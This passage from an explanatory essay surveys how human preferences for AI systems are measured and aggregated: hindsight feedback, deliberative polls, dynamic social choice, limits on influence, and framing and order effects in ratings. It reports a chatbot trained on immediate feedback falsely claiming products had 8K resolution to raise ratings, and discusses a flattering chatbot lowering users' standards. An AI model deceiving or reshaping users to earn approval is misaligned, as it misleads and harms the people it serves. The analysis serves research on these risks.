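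$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If suitable televisions cost $400 and $500, buying the dearer one scores 0.8.

For training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. When the chatbot learned from immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while the customers' benefit fell below zero. In one example, it said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained on feedback given after the simulated outcome truthfully said that none had it.

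Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
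|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly tied, with the worse one slightly ahead. The returns also show a large gap between what people chose and what they endorsed. Most buyers who used the first chatbot bought something they didn't want to keep.

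This supports the repair in cases like Ron's. The experimenters gave people their requirements, so what they wanted stayed the same and hindsight only corrected what they believed. The theory behind the method also assumes that each user's preferences are fixed. According to the theory, even an inaccurate simulation can help because the simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. But a chatbot that could change what customers want might still get better hindsight ratings by doing so. Rating after the fact is a form of the final objective, which rewards converting Bob.

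### Second thoughts two days later

People outside the laboratory have their own aims and face real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, most of them about homework, and 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

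People revised their ratings of the answer's relevance in 54 of the 71 conversations, and of how much they trusted it in 40. Trust fell in 32 of those 40. Trust was the only one of the five rated qualities to show a statistically significant change ($p = 0.045$), which is weak evidence when there are five tests. All 29 changes to the clarity ratings were downward, but the overall change wasn't significant, presumably because only a few people made them.

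The study also had no comparison group that rated the conversations again without a prompting event, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. If the first ratings were mostly high, even random changes would tend to lower them, because they had little room to rise.

The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant relied on the chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another read several papers after a conversation about a school project and raised their rating. New information changed both participants' judgments, as informed-preference theories predict.

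A third participant said that the repeated survey questions made the chatbot's habit of affirming everything more noticeable, and became more sceptical of its praise. Answering the questions changed how the participant judged the chatbot. This may well have made the participant wiser, but somebody who never took the survey might not have changed in the same way. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as correct.

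### What a weekend of discussion does to rankings

Both studies look at people judging alone. For a vote, it also matters how reflection changes a group's preferences, and the best evidence on this comes from deliberative polls. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Participants then answer the interview questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) analysed nine of these polls, in which people ranked options on thirteen issues.

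They measured how many rankings fit a common line. Suppose the options for producing electricity run from coal (cheap and dirty) through natural gas to wind (clean and expensive). Someone whose favourite is wind should then put gas second and coal last. A ranking is single-peaked if the options get steadily worse for that person as they move away from the favourite in either direction. If $m$ of the $n$ participants have single-peaked rankings on whichever line fits the most people, the measure is

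$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

If everyone fits ($S = 1$), majority preferences can't form a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle of the line beats every other option. If $S$ is lower, cycles are possible, but they become less likely as $S$ approaches 1.

Of the 23 raters in the first example, 19 fit the line A–C–B, so $S$ is 0.83. The other four rank A first, B second and C last, which puts the middle option at the bottom, and the majorities run in a circle. If these four move C above B after some discussion, $S$ rises to 1 and the circle disappears, though nobody's favourite has changed. C then beats B by 14 to 9 and A by 15 to 8. Instant runoff still picks A, so voting rules can disagree even when every rater fits the same line.

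The real polls moved in the same direction, except on issues that people had already heard a lot about.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average $S$ before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 |
| Moderate (broader goals for electricity in Texas) | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 |
| High (such as the British monarchy) | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The starting values aren't strictly comparable, because three options fit a line more easily than five do, but the same pattern of changes appears when List and colleagues roughly adjust for this. In one poll, the organisers randomised which of two topics each half of the participants discussed first, and the results suggest that most of the increase came from the discussions themselves.

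The participants came closer to agreeing on what their disagreement was about, but agreed slightly less on the best option. List and colleagues measured agreement on the best option by adding up the squared shares of first choices, which is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. This measure fell by 0.05 on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues.

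Learning seems to have contributed to the rise in $S$, though participants may also have copied the rankings of politicians they liked. Scores on factual questions rose by about 22 points out of 100, and $S$ rose more among the participants who knew more at the end (0.15, against 0.05 for the others). However, knowing the facts is only a rough sign of careful thought.

This helps voting models in one respect, because more structured rankings are easier to combine. But the option that beat all the others head to head changed on eight of the thirteen issues, so the same people voting under the same rule would often have made different decisions before and after the weekend.

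Deliberation sometimes created the added structure rather than revealing it. On some issues the options fell along an obvious line, such as whether an airport should have more flights, the same number or none. The broader goals for electricity, such as low costs, a clean environment and reliable supply, had no obvious line, but people's rankings of them also became more structured. List and colleagues conclude that in such cases deliberation helps people construct a shared ordering. Different briefing materials might have led them to construct a different one, which is the framing problem again on a larger scale.

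The people who reflect are also only a small share of those the system will serve. A few hundred participants can spend a weekend discussing electricity policy, but millions of users can't do the same for every contested chatbot answer. For everyone else, the reflection is hypothetical, and the participants' conclusions are an estimate of what those people would have said if they had taken part.

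It is also unknown whether answers given on reflection are more stable than immediate ones. The shoppers, the extension's users and the poll participants each answered once before reflecting and once after. To test stability, researchers would need to ask a third time, after another round of reflection with different materials or the arguments in a different order. The second answers often drew on better information, but another round of reflection might change them as much as the first round changed the original answers.

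## Social choice for preferences that change over time

Participants in the deliberative polls had one set of rankings before their weekend of discussion and another after it, and some presumably changed their minds again later. Anyone who counts reflective preferences has to choose one of these profiles as the right one. Dynamic social choice instead lets the profile change over time. But it still requires people to have definite preferences at each moment for the rule to take as input, so constructed preferences and framing effects remain a problem.

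### Fairness over many rounds

One reason to consider repeated votes together is that the same people may lose every time. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of five friends who choose where to go together each week. If three always want X and the other two always want Y, majority rule picks X every week.

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) studies rules that correct for this by tracking who has got their way. Under one rule, a voter who approved of $s$ past winners has a weight of $1/(s+1)$. In the first week X wins by 3 to 2. Each of its supporters then has a weight of one half, so Y wins the second week by 2 to 1.5. X wins the third by 1.5 to 1, and the fourth is a tie. However the friends break the tie, X wins three of the first five weeks and Y wins two, in proportion to their numbers of supporters.

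The drawback is that a voter who has won many times has so little weight that they can then lose arbitrarily many times in a row. Another rule adds one to a voter's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after each win. With five voters, nobody loses more than seven times in a row under this rule, but wins are no longer guaranteed to be proportional.

These rules let people change their minds, but they base each person's weight on what that person approved of at the time, which can give odd results. Someone who got their way for nine weeks and now regrets all nine outings still has a weight of only a tenth. The rules also can't detect influence. If going to X every week wins over the two friends who wanted Y, all five people count as satisfied, just as they would if the group had found somewhere they all already liked.

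*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) distinguishes between non-adaptive and adaptive changes in preferences. Non-adaptive preferences change for outside reasons, as when someone avoids meat on Fridays. Adaptive preferences respond to earlier decisions, as when someone won't eat at the same restaurant twice in a row. Adaptive preferences in this sense needn't involve settling for poor options. An AI system that influences its users makes their preferences adaptive.

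Much of the work on fairness over time covers only the non-adaptive case. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), the rule takes the profiles for all rounds as input, which makes sense only if later preferences don't depend on earlier winners. In *Online Temporal Voting* (2026), the rule uses only past and current ballots and decides each round as though it were the last. Such a rule never picks a worse outcome in one round to change voters' preferences for the next, but it may still change them as a side effect.

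### Treating profiles as states

*Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) models the adaptive case, in which a group's choices change its members' preferences. Its main example is MoveOn, an online advocacy group with more than five million members at the time. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' opinions change, and those changes should affect which cause MoveOn picks next.

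They describe this as a Markov decision process, the same framework that Carroll and colleagues later adapted to a single user. Each state is a whole preference profile, with every member's ranking of the causes. Each action is a choice of cause. Each member $i$ has a transition model $P_i$, which gives the probability of any new ranking given the member's old ranking and the chosen cause. If the profile is $s$ and the group chooses $a$, the probability that the next profile is $s'$ is

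$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i} P_i\big(s'(i) \mid s(i), a\big)$$

where $s(i)$ is member $i$'s ranking in profile $s$.

A policy, like a social choice function, picks a cause for every possible profile, so one can test policies against the usual axioms for voting rules. Some axioms are local, meaning that one can check them separately for each profile. Pareto optimality is local, and forbids choosing a cause if everyone prefers some other cause to it. Condorcet consistency is also local, and requires choosing any cause that beats every other head to head. A ban on dictators is not local, because a dictator is someone who gets their favourite cause in every profile.

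The designer also supplies a reward function, such as one that gives a point whenever the group chooses an option that beats all others head to head. The policy with the highest total reward may violate basic axioms, so Parkes and Procaccia look for the best policy that obeys a given axiom. For a local axiom, they give every forbidden choice a reward of minus infinity and solve the problem as usual.

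The main difficulty is the number of profiles. Ten members can rank three causes in about 60 million ways. But if all members have the same transition model, and neither the axiom nor the reward depends on who holds which ranking, the planner only needs to know how many members hold each ranking, which leaves 3,003 cases. The calculation then stays manageable for large groups with few causes and few types of member.

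Local axioms govern what the group chooses in each profile, but not which profiles it reaches. Suppose four of five members prefer cause x and one prefers y, and each campaign wins over one more member to the chosen cause. A designer who favours y can choose it every time without violating Pareto optimality, because at least one member always prefers it. After four campaigns, everyone prefers y. If the designer must follow the majority instead, the group chooses x, and everyone prefers x after one campaign. In a longer version of their paper, Parkes and Procaccia mention a designer with a favourite alternative and a party leader trying to unite members behind a bill as possible applications.

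The product formula also assumes that members don't influence each other. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues, 2023) models people who revise their rankings after hearing from their neighbours, and suggests that "true" preferences are perhaps the stable ones. But a group could be stable with everyone preferring x or with everyone preferring y, so stability wouldn't show which of the two causes the members truly preferred.

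### When the planner overrules everyone

Kulkarni and Neth, in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, apply axioms to the reward function instead of the policy. They assume that people's preferences come as numerical utilities, and they impose four conditions on how the reward ranks options in any profile $U$:

- If everyone gets more utility from one option than from another, it has the higher reward.
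- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- The ranking doesn't depend on who holds which preferences.
- The ranking stays the same if one multiplies everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or adds a constant to all of one person's utilities.

The last condition lets the planner compare people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are overall. Kulkarni and Neth prove that a reward function meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks options by total utility:

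$$R(U, x) \geq R(U, y) \iff \sum_i U_i(x) \geq \sum_i U_i(y)$$

To evaluate a policy $\pi$ over time, they use the Bellman equation, which adds the reward now to the expected value of what follows:

$$V(\pi, s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(\pi, s')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Now suppose that three people each get 10 from x today and 8 from y. After x, the best option is worth 2 to each of them in every later round. After y, it is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the later rounds together count nine times as much as today ($0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$). If the reward is total utility, the two courses are worth

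$$x: \; 30 + 9 \times 6 = 84 \qquad\qquad y: \; 24 + 9 \times 30 = 294$$

The planner picks y, although all three people prefer x. It would do so with any discount factor above 0.2.

Pareto therefore holds for the reward, which is 30 for x and 24 for y, but fails for the policy. Parkes and Procaccia think MoveOn's members "would be outraged" if the organization chose a cause they all liked less than another. Kulkarni and Neth reply that this version of Pareto may suit some settings, such as sequential voting, but isn't compelling when the aim is long-run welfare.

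Who is right depends on what the 10 and the 8 measure. If they measure only how much people enjoy today's round, all three might support y once they know what comes next, just as someone who finds scales boring may still want to practise the piano. But if the three have already taken the consequences into account and still prefer x, the planner is overruling a unanimous, informed decision for the sake of preferences that nobody has yet.

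### Making people easy to please

The calculation also leaves out why people get 10 after choosing y. Option y might be a demanding course that opens up better options. Or x and y might be two styles of chatbot. Chatbot x points out flaws in users' work, and they become so discerning that even the best answer is later worth only 2 to them. Chatbot y praises everything, and users stop checking, so any answer is worth 10 to them. The totals are still 84 and 294, but the planner now picks y because it lowers people's standards.

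One might hope to avoid this with a different reward function, and the four conditions do allow one. They only restrict how the reward ranks options within a profile, whereas the totals also depend on comparing a 2 in one profile with a 10 in another. Suppose the reward measures how far a choice falls short of the best available option:

$$R'(U, a) = \sum_i U_i(a) - \max_b \sum_i U_i(b)$$

The shortfall reward ranks the options within each profile by total utility, so it satisfies all four conditions. But under this reward, x scores 0 today and y scores −6. The best option in each later round always scores 0, so the planner picks x. Kulkarni and Neth treat their result as equivalent to a stronger claim, that the reward is a single increasing function of total utility across all profiles. The shortfall reward is a counterexample to the stronger claim.

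The new reward removes the incentive to make people easy to please, but it also makes the planner short-sighted. The planner can always earn 0, the best possible score, by choosing the option with the highest total utility in the current round, so it never accepts a worse round today for better ones later. It would reject the demanding course along with the flattering chatbot, and it needs information beyond the utilities to tell them apart.

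### Weighing past, present and future selves

Both reward functions judge each round only by the preferences people have in that round. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person making a decision should also consider what their past and future selves value. The philosopher treats these selves like members of a group and takes a weighted average of their utilities for each outcome $o$:

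$$U(o) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

People's beliefs don't need to be averaged in this way, because a rational person's current beliefs already reflect what they know about their beliefs at other times.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who has to choose between conservation work and the police. Conservation suits her current values better, but police work would probably lead her to value conformity more, and she would then like the job slightly better than she would have liked conservation. To use invented numbers, suppose she now rates conservation at 7 and the police at 3. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same. If she joins the police, she will come to rate that job at 8. With a weight of $\alpha$ on her current self and the rest on her later self, the police job scores $3\alpha + 8(1-\alpha)$. This exceeds conservation's 7 only if $\alpha$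 is below 0.2, so with equal weights she should choose conservation.

The weights can determine the decision, but the rational part of the theory requires only that they add up to 1. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the current one, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices a person now benefits from. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests the first suggestion with the example of Fernando, who can make a binding commitment now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to his current values favours charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. For her, the same weighting favours committing to the portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give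 more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that weighting, but someone has to judge which values are morally better.

To use this method for a vote, a planner would need weights for every self of every voter, including selves that exist only if the planner brings them about. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that one can separate the weights from the utilities. Bob's score of −100 for seeing conspiracy theories may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

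The planner could instead combine everyone's preferences about the whole future once and never revisit the result. But *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that with infinitely many periods and bounded utilities, some finite run of early periods decides everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the first 22 rounds carry 90% of the total weight. The paper considers this little better than a dictatorship of the first period, and looks for a compromise between present and future decision makers.

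### Limits on how a system may change people

The limits that Kanwal and Tran would place on a system's influence take the form of five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back with their final preferences, the person is not too dissatisfied with how things went |
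| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow, on average |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about the person's preferences, the more it keeps their options open |

The condition on factual errors is an advance because it can distinguish Bob from Diana despite their identical scores. Bob's change of heart depends on false beliefs, while Diana's depends on having exercised. However, Kanwal and Tran limit the condition to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement.

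Bounded influence is harder to get right. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ for the system's policy, $\pi_0$ for the baseline and $d$ for a measure of distance. One part of the condition sets a total budget $B$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t], \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

Another part limits the distance at each step. Because the budget covers the sum over all steps, a change uses up more of it the longer it lasts. If a student's taste for mathematics stays 0.1 above the baseline, it uses up a budget of 1 in ten steps and eventually exceeds any budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, who might have had the same effect, but somebody still has to decide how good that tutor is.

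The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a system is equally likely to push a politically moderate user to either extreme. The user's expected position remains in the middle, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence, because it compares the probabilities of the different paths a user's preferences could take over time.

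Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, which Pettigrew illustrates with the case of Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't. That she will be glad is a bad reason not to wait. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) uses the same case against the hindsight test for nudges. It argues that requiring approval beforehand as well doesn't rescue the test, and draws on the weighted average to look for a better one.

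Inner coherence doesn't determine which of two conflicting preferences should change. If someone wants to read more novels but keeps watching short videos, a system could resolve the conflict by helping them read or by getting them to stop caring about novels.

The flattering chatbot could slowly lower its users' standards without telling them anything false. They would feel less torn and be glad of the result. If the chatbot were confident about what they wanted, the condition about keeping options open would barely constrain it. Only the total budget for influence would be likely to stop it, and with a similar baseline that budget would also stop a good mathematics tutor.

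Kanwal and Tran present their conditions as a starting point and leave open the distance measures, the limits and the baseline. They acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments and that other sets of conditions are possible. Any voting model has to deal with many users, whose preferences affect each other, and Kanwal and Tran say this makes the problem harder.

### What the planner would have to know

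All these models require a good prediction of how each decision would change people. Parkes and Procaccia take the transition models as given, though they suggest an organisation could start by sorting members into a few rough types and refine these over time. Kulkarni and Neth assume the planner knows the probabilities. In practice, a developer has to try y on some people to learn what it does to them, and a slow change in their values might take years to appear.

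A planner who maximises expected totals wouldn't wait for good evidence, however. Suppose that y leads to the better future with probability $p$, and otherwise to the same future as x. Its expected total is then

$$24 + 9 \times \big(30p + 6(1-p)\big) = 78 + 216p$$

This exceeds the 84 points for x whenever $p$ is above 1/36, so a 3% chance that y will change people in the right way is enough for the planner to overrule all three. A planner who had to respect Pareto optimality in every profile could not overrule them. This is a good argument for Parkes and Procaccia's version when the predictions are poor.

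A planner with better predictions would still have to judge which changes are good. In these models, that judgment is part of the designer's reward function, the weights on different selves, or the limits on influence. Kanwal and Tran reasonably suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a system that barely affects its users could use a simpler model of their preferences. For a more influential system, people could vote on which changes they would welcome. But the system can also influence the preferences they bring to that vote, and holding the vote only once, before release, would risk lock-in.

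## How the form of the question changes human feedback

Even dynamic social choice depends on invariance, which means that equivalent questions have to yield the same preference profile. The classic evidence against invariance comes from choices about gambles, an imaginary epidemic and highway budgets. That evidence doesn't show that invariance fails in the data used to train AI systems, or that any failures there would change the result of a vote. A new format might reverse a rater's ranking of two answers, or it might only make the rater's grades higher or more spread out. Reversals matter most for a vote if they mostly go in the same direction.

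### Grades against side-by-side choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early systematic comparison of grading answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs, though the models it used are now obsolete. Thirteen crowdworkers graded single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers in 500 pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments into each verdict, then checked whether the answer with the higher grade was also preferred in the pair. They ran the same test on 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

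| Verdicts from grades and from choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore gave different results on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5 (the paper's introduction swaps these figures). But in three quarters of the human disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. Two responses can easily get the same grade on a seven-point scale, especially if the researchers rounded average grades to whole numbers here, as they did elsewhere in the study. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs people judged, about a third of the pairs where both formats gave a winner.

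Even those reversals may owe little to the format, because different people did the grading and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth person's side-by-side choice matched the verdict of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. The agreement was 62.7%. Scored in the same way, the agreement between grades and choices is

$$40.6\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 45.0\% = 63.1\%$$

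So changing both the format and the people produced no more disagreement than changing only the people. But two panels of three should agree more often than one person and a panel, so the comparison isn't exact and format may still have some effect. The GPT-3.5 results are cleaner evidence of a format effect because the same model answered in both formats. It picked opposite winners in 38% of the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

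The format also affected which trained system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its grades. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and people judged the one each reward model scored highest against an answer from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points this selection added to Alpaca's usual win rate.

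| | People chose side by side | People graded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on choices | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Reward model trained on grades | +5.3 | +5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the system trained on the same kind of feedback. The evidence is good when people choose between responses side by side, but the 0.7-point advantage in grades is well within sampling error. A developer would therefore find a clear winner using side-by-side choices but something close to a tie using grades.

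### Harsh and lenient raters

Some differences between formats don't change how anyone ranks the items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments about aesthetics, found that raters used the same scale in very different ways. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most lenient. One rater gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Raters agreed more when they compared items side by side. Their correlations with the group's ranking ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, versus 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items separately.

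Differences in how raters use the grading scale can change the winner if developers average the grades, but they can't affect a majority vote or a Borda count, which use only each person's ranking. Suppose one rater gives answer A a 5 and answer B a 1, while two others give A a 3 and B a 4. A has the higher average, 3.67 to 3, although two of the three raters prefer B. If the first rater had expressed the same preference with a 4 and a 3, B would have won by 3.67 to 3.33. When different people grade the two answers, an answer can also lose because its rater was harsher. Developers can avoid both problems by using only the order of each rater's own grades.

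### A game in which the values are known

In ordinary feedback, researchers know what raters value only from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by using a simple delivery game and telling people how it was scored. Moving a van one square loses a point, collecting a coin earns a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. People learned these values, then compared short clips of two routes.

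There are two sensible ways to compare clips. One is to count the points collected so far, which researchers call partial return. The other is to ask how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible play, which they call regret. If $\Sigma r$ is the number of points collected in the clip, and $V^*$ is the most one can still earn from a given position, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\Sigma r + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

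Suppose the van starts seven squares from its destination. On one route it makes three moves straight towards it, for −3 points, and can still earn 46. On the other it detours to pick up two coins, for −1 point, which leaves it eight squares away and able to earn only 42 more. Someone who knows every value in the game could reasonably choose the clip of either route, because the detour has more points so far but the direct route will finish with 43 against 41.

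Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to lead people towards one rule or the other. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | People per group | Points so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant totals beside each clip | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
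| Train them in one game, ask about another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the totals had a large effect, even though every group answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, raised the match with the intended rule by about ten points. Asking which "reflects better decision-making" made no detectable difference. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two rewordings significantly increased the match with its intended rule.

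The groups had only nine or ten people each, and the significance tests treat their hundreds of answers as independent, so a few unusual people could account for much of an effect. Some of the interventions also aren't frames in the strict sense, since people would probably agree that a question about immediate outcomes differs from one about what they prefer. The displayed totals are the strongest evidence for a failure of invariance, though some participants may have taken them as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

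These shifts would not cancel out in a vote, because they push people the same way whenever the two rules disagree. Training also seems to have changed people's answers more than their views. People trained to count the points already scored rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, while those trained to judge the quality of decisions rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two rules mostly agree when a rater judges a single chatbot answer, so the problem is more likely to arise in long conversations and tasks with many steps.

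### What people say they want and what they reward

A developer could also ask people about their general priorities instead of having them judge particular answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the two approaches using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities of an AI system were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt.

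Of all the features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, and the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others was rated 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for the model and the answer's other features. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower.

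Much of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they reward may come from how researchers measure the qualities that people name. When Chen and colleagues used features of the text as measures, the weight on the matching feature rose by only 0.09 points for each standard deviation of extra importance that someone gave a quality, with a standard error of 0.08. But some of these measures were crude, such as counting numbers and capitalised words to measure how factual and informative a text was. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each model was, the figure rose to 0.93 and was clearly above zero.

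More specific requests helped predict how much weight people gave to length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. If the survey had asked directly about length, the two methods might have produced more similar results.

The preference for length wouldn't cancel out in a vote, because most people share it. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate longer answers lower, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers should win easily.

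This may not be a mistake, since longer answers often contain more information, and the participants perceived them as more factual and informative. The effect also isn't universal. In the human choices that Bansal and colleagues collected, the winning and losing answers both averaged 49.5 words, though a cap on length may have left little room for a difference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that its Hindi annotators favoured longer responses especially often.

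Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. This is a shared factual error, so the remedy is to check the claims. The effects of length and tone don't violate invariance by themselves, because neither is a feature of the question. They would if one question format made raters notice length or tone more than another did.

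### Which answer comes first

The order of presentation is a frame in the strict sense, but the evidence suggests it has little effect on people's answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used randomly ordered comparisons, and people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. In the PRISM survey, changing the order of the questions moved the average importance of a quality by at most 1.4 points out of 100.

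AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, are affected much more by the order of the answers. Given the same comparisons as the people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored the first answer more often. When shown each pair in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first both times for 15.0% of pairs, and whichever came second for 4.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which an AI judge chose between two texts, and found that order alone decided between 8% and 84% of the choices in each run, with a median of 40%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that order can also affect reward models when they see several options in a list, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions.

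Random order turns this into an even error. Suppose a judge would prefer a new system's answer 30% of the time on its merits, but simply takes the first answer in 40% of cases. With random order, the new system gets

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.38$$

of the votes and still loses. If the developer always shows the new system first, it gets $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58$ and wins. Order effects can therefore change a winner, but they are among the easiest problems to fix.

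### Letting people decline to choose

Many comparison forms allow a draw, but what a draw means is disputed. On public sites where users compare two anonymous chatbots, rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two are equally good and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from one such site, Chatbot Arena, in which 30 to 40% of votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes about 1 to 3% more accurate on average, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings.

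*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. In its sample of frequently compared pairs from the same site, the median tie rate was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Voters can also choose a draw because they are dissatisfied with both answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that when voters could mark both answers as bad, 17.0% of votes were for that option and another 18.7% were ordinary ties. A form with a single button for draws would combine the two.

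With only two options, how ties are counted changes the margin but never the winner, because the same option stays ahead whether ties are dropped or split as half a vote for each side. But offering a tie can change the winner if one side's supporters are more willing to use it. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose, but Y wins by 5 to 4 when people may decline and seven do.

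One study asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. A group of 60 had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time. The more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the first group. In the second group, that patient got 89% if one drops the coin answers and 77% if one splits them equally, so neither standard way of counting them reproduced the forced vote.

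A larger study with 132 people in each group suggests why. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to each person who used the coin. For 27% of these people, the best model was that they decline to choose when the patients seem about equally deserving, which is what splitting the vote assumes. For another 21%, the best model was that they decline when both patients have a strong claim. Across the studies, when two patients differed only by one drink a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but most people who could flip a coin preferred to do so.

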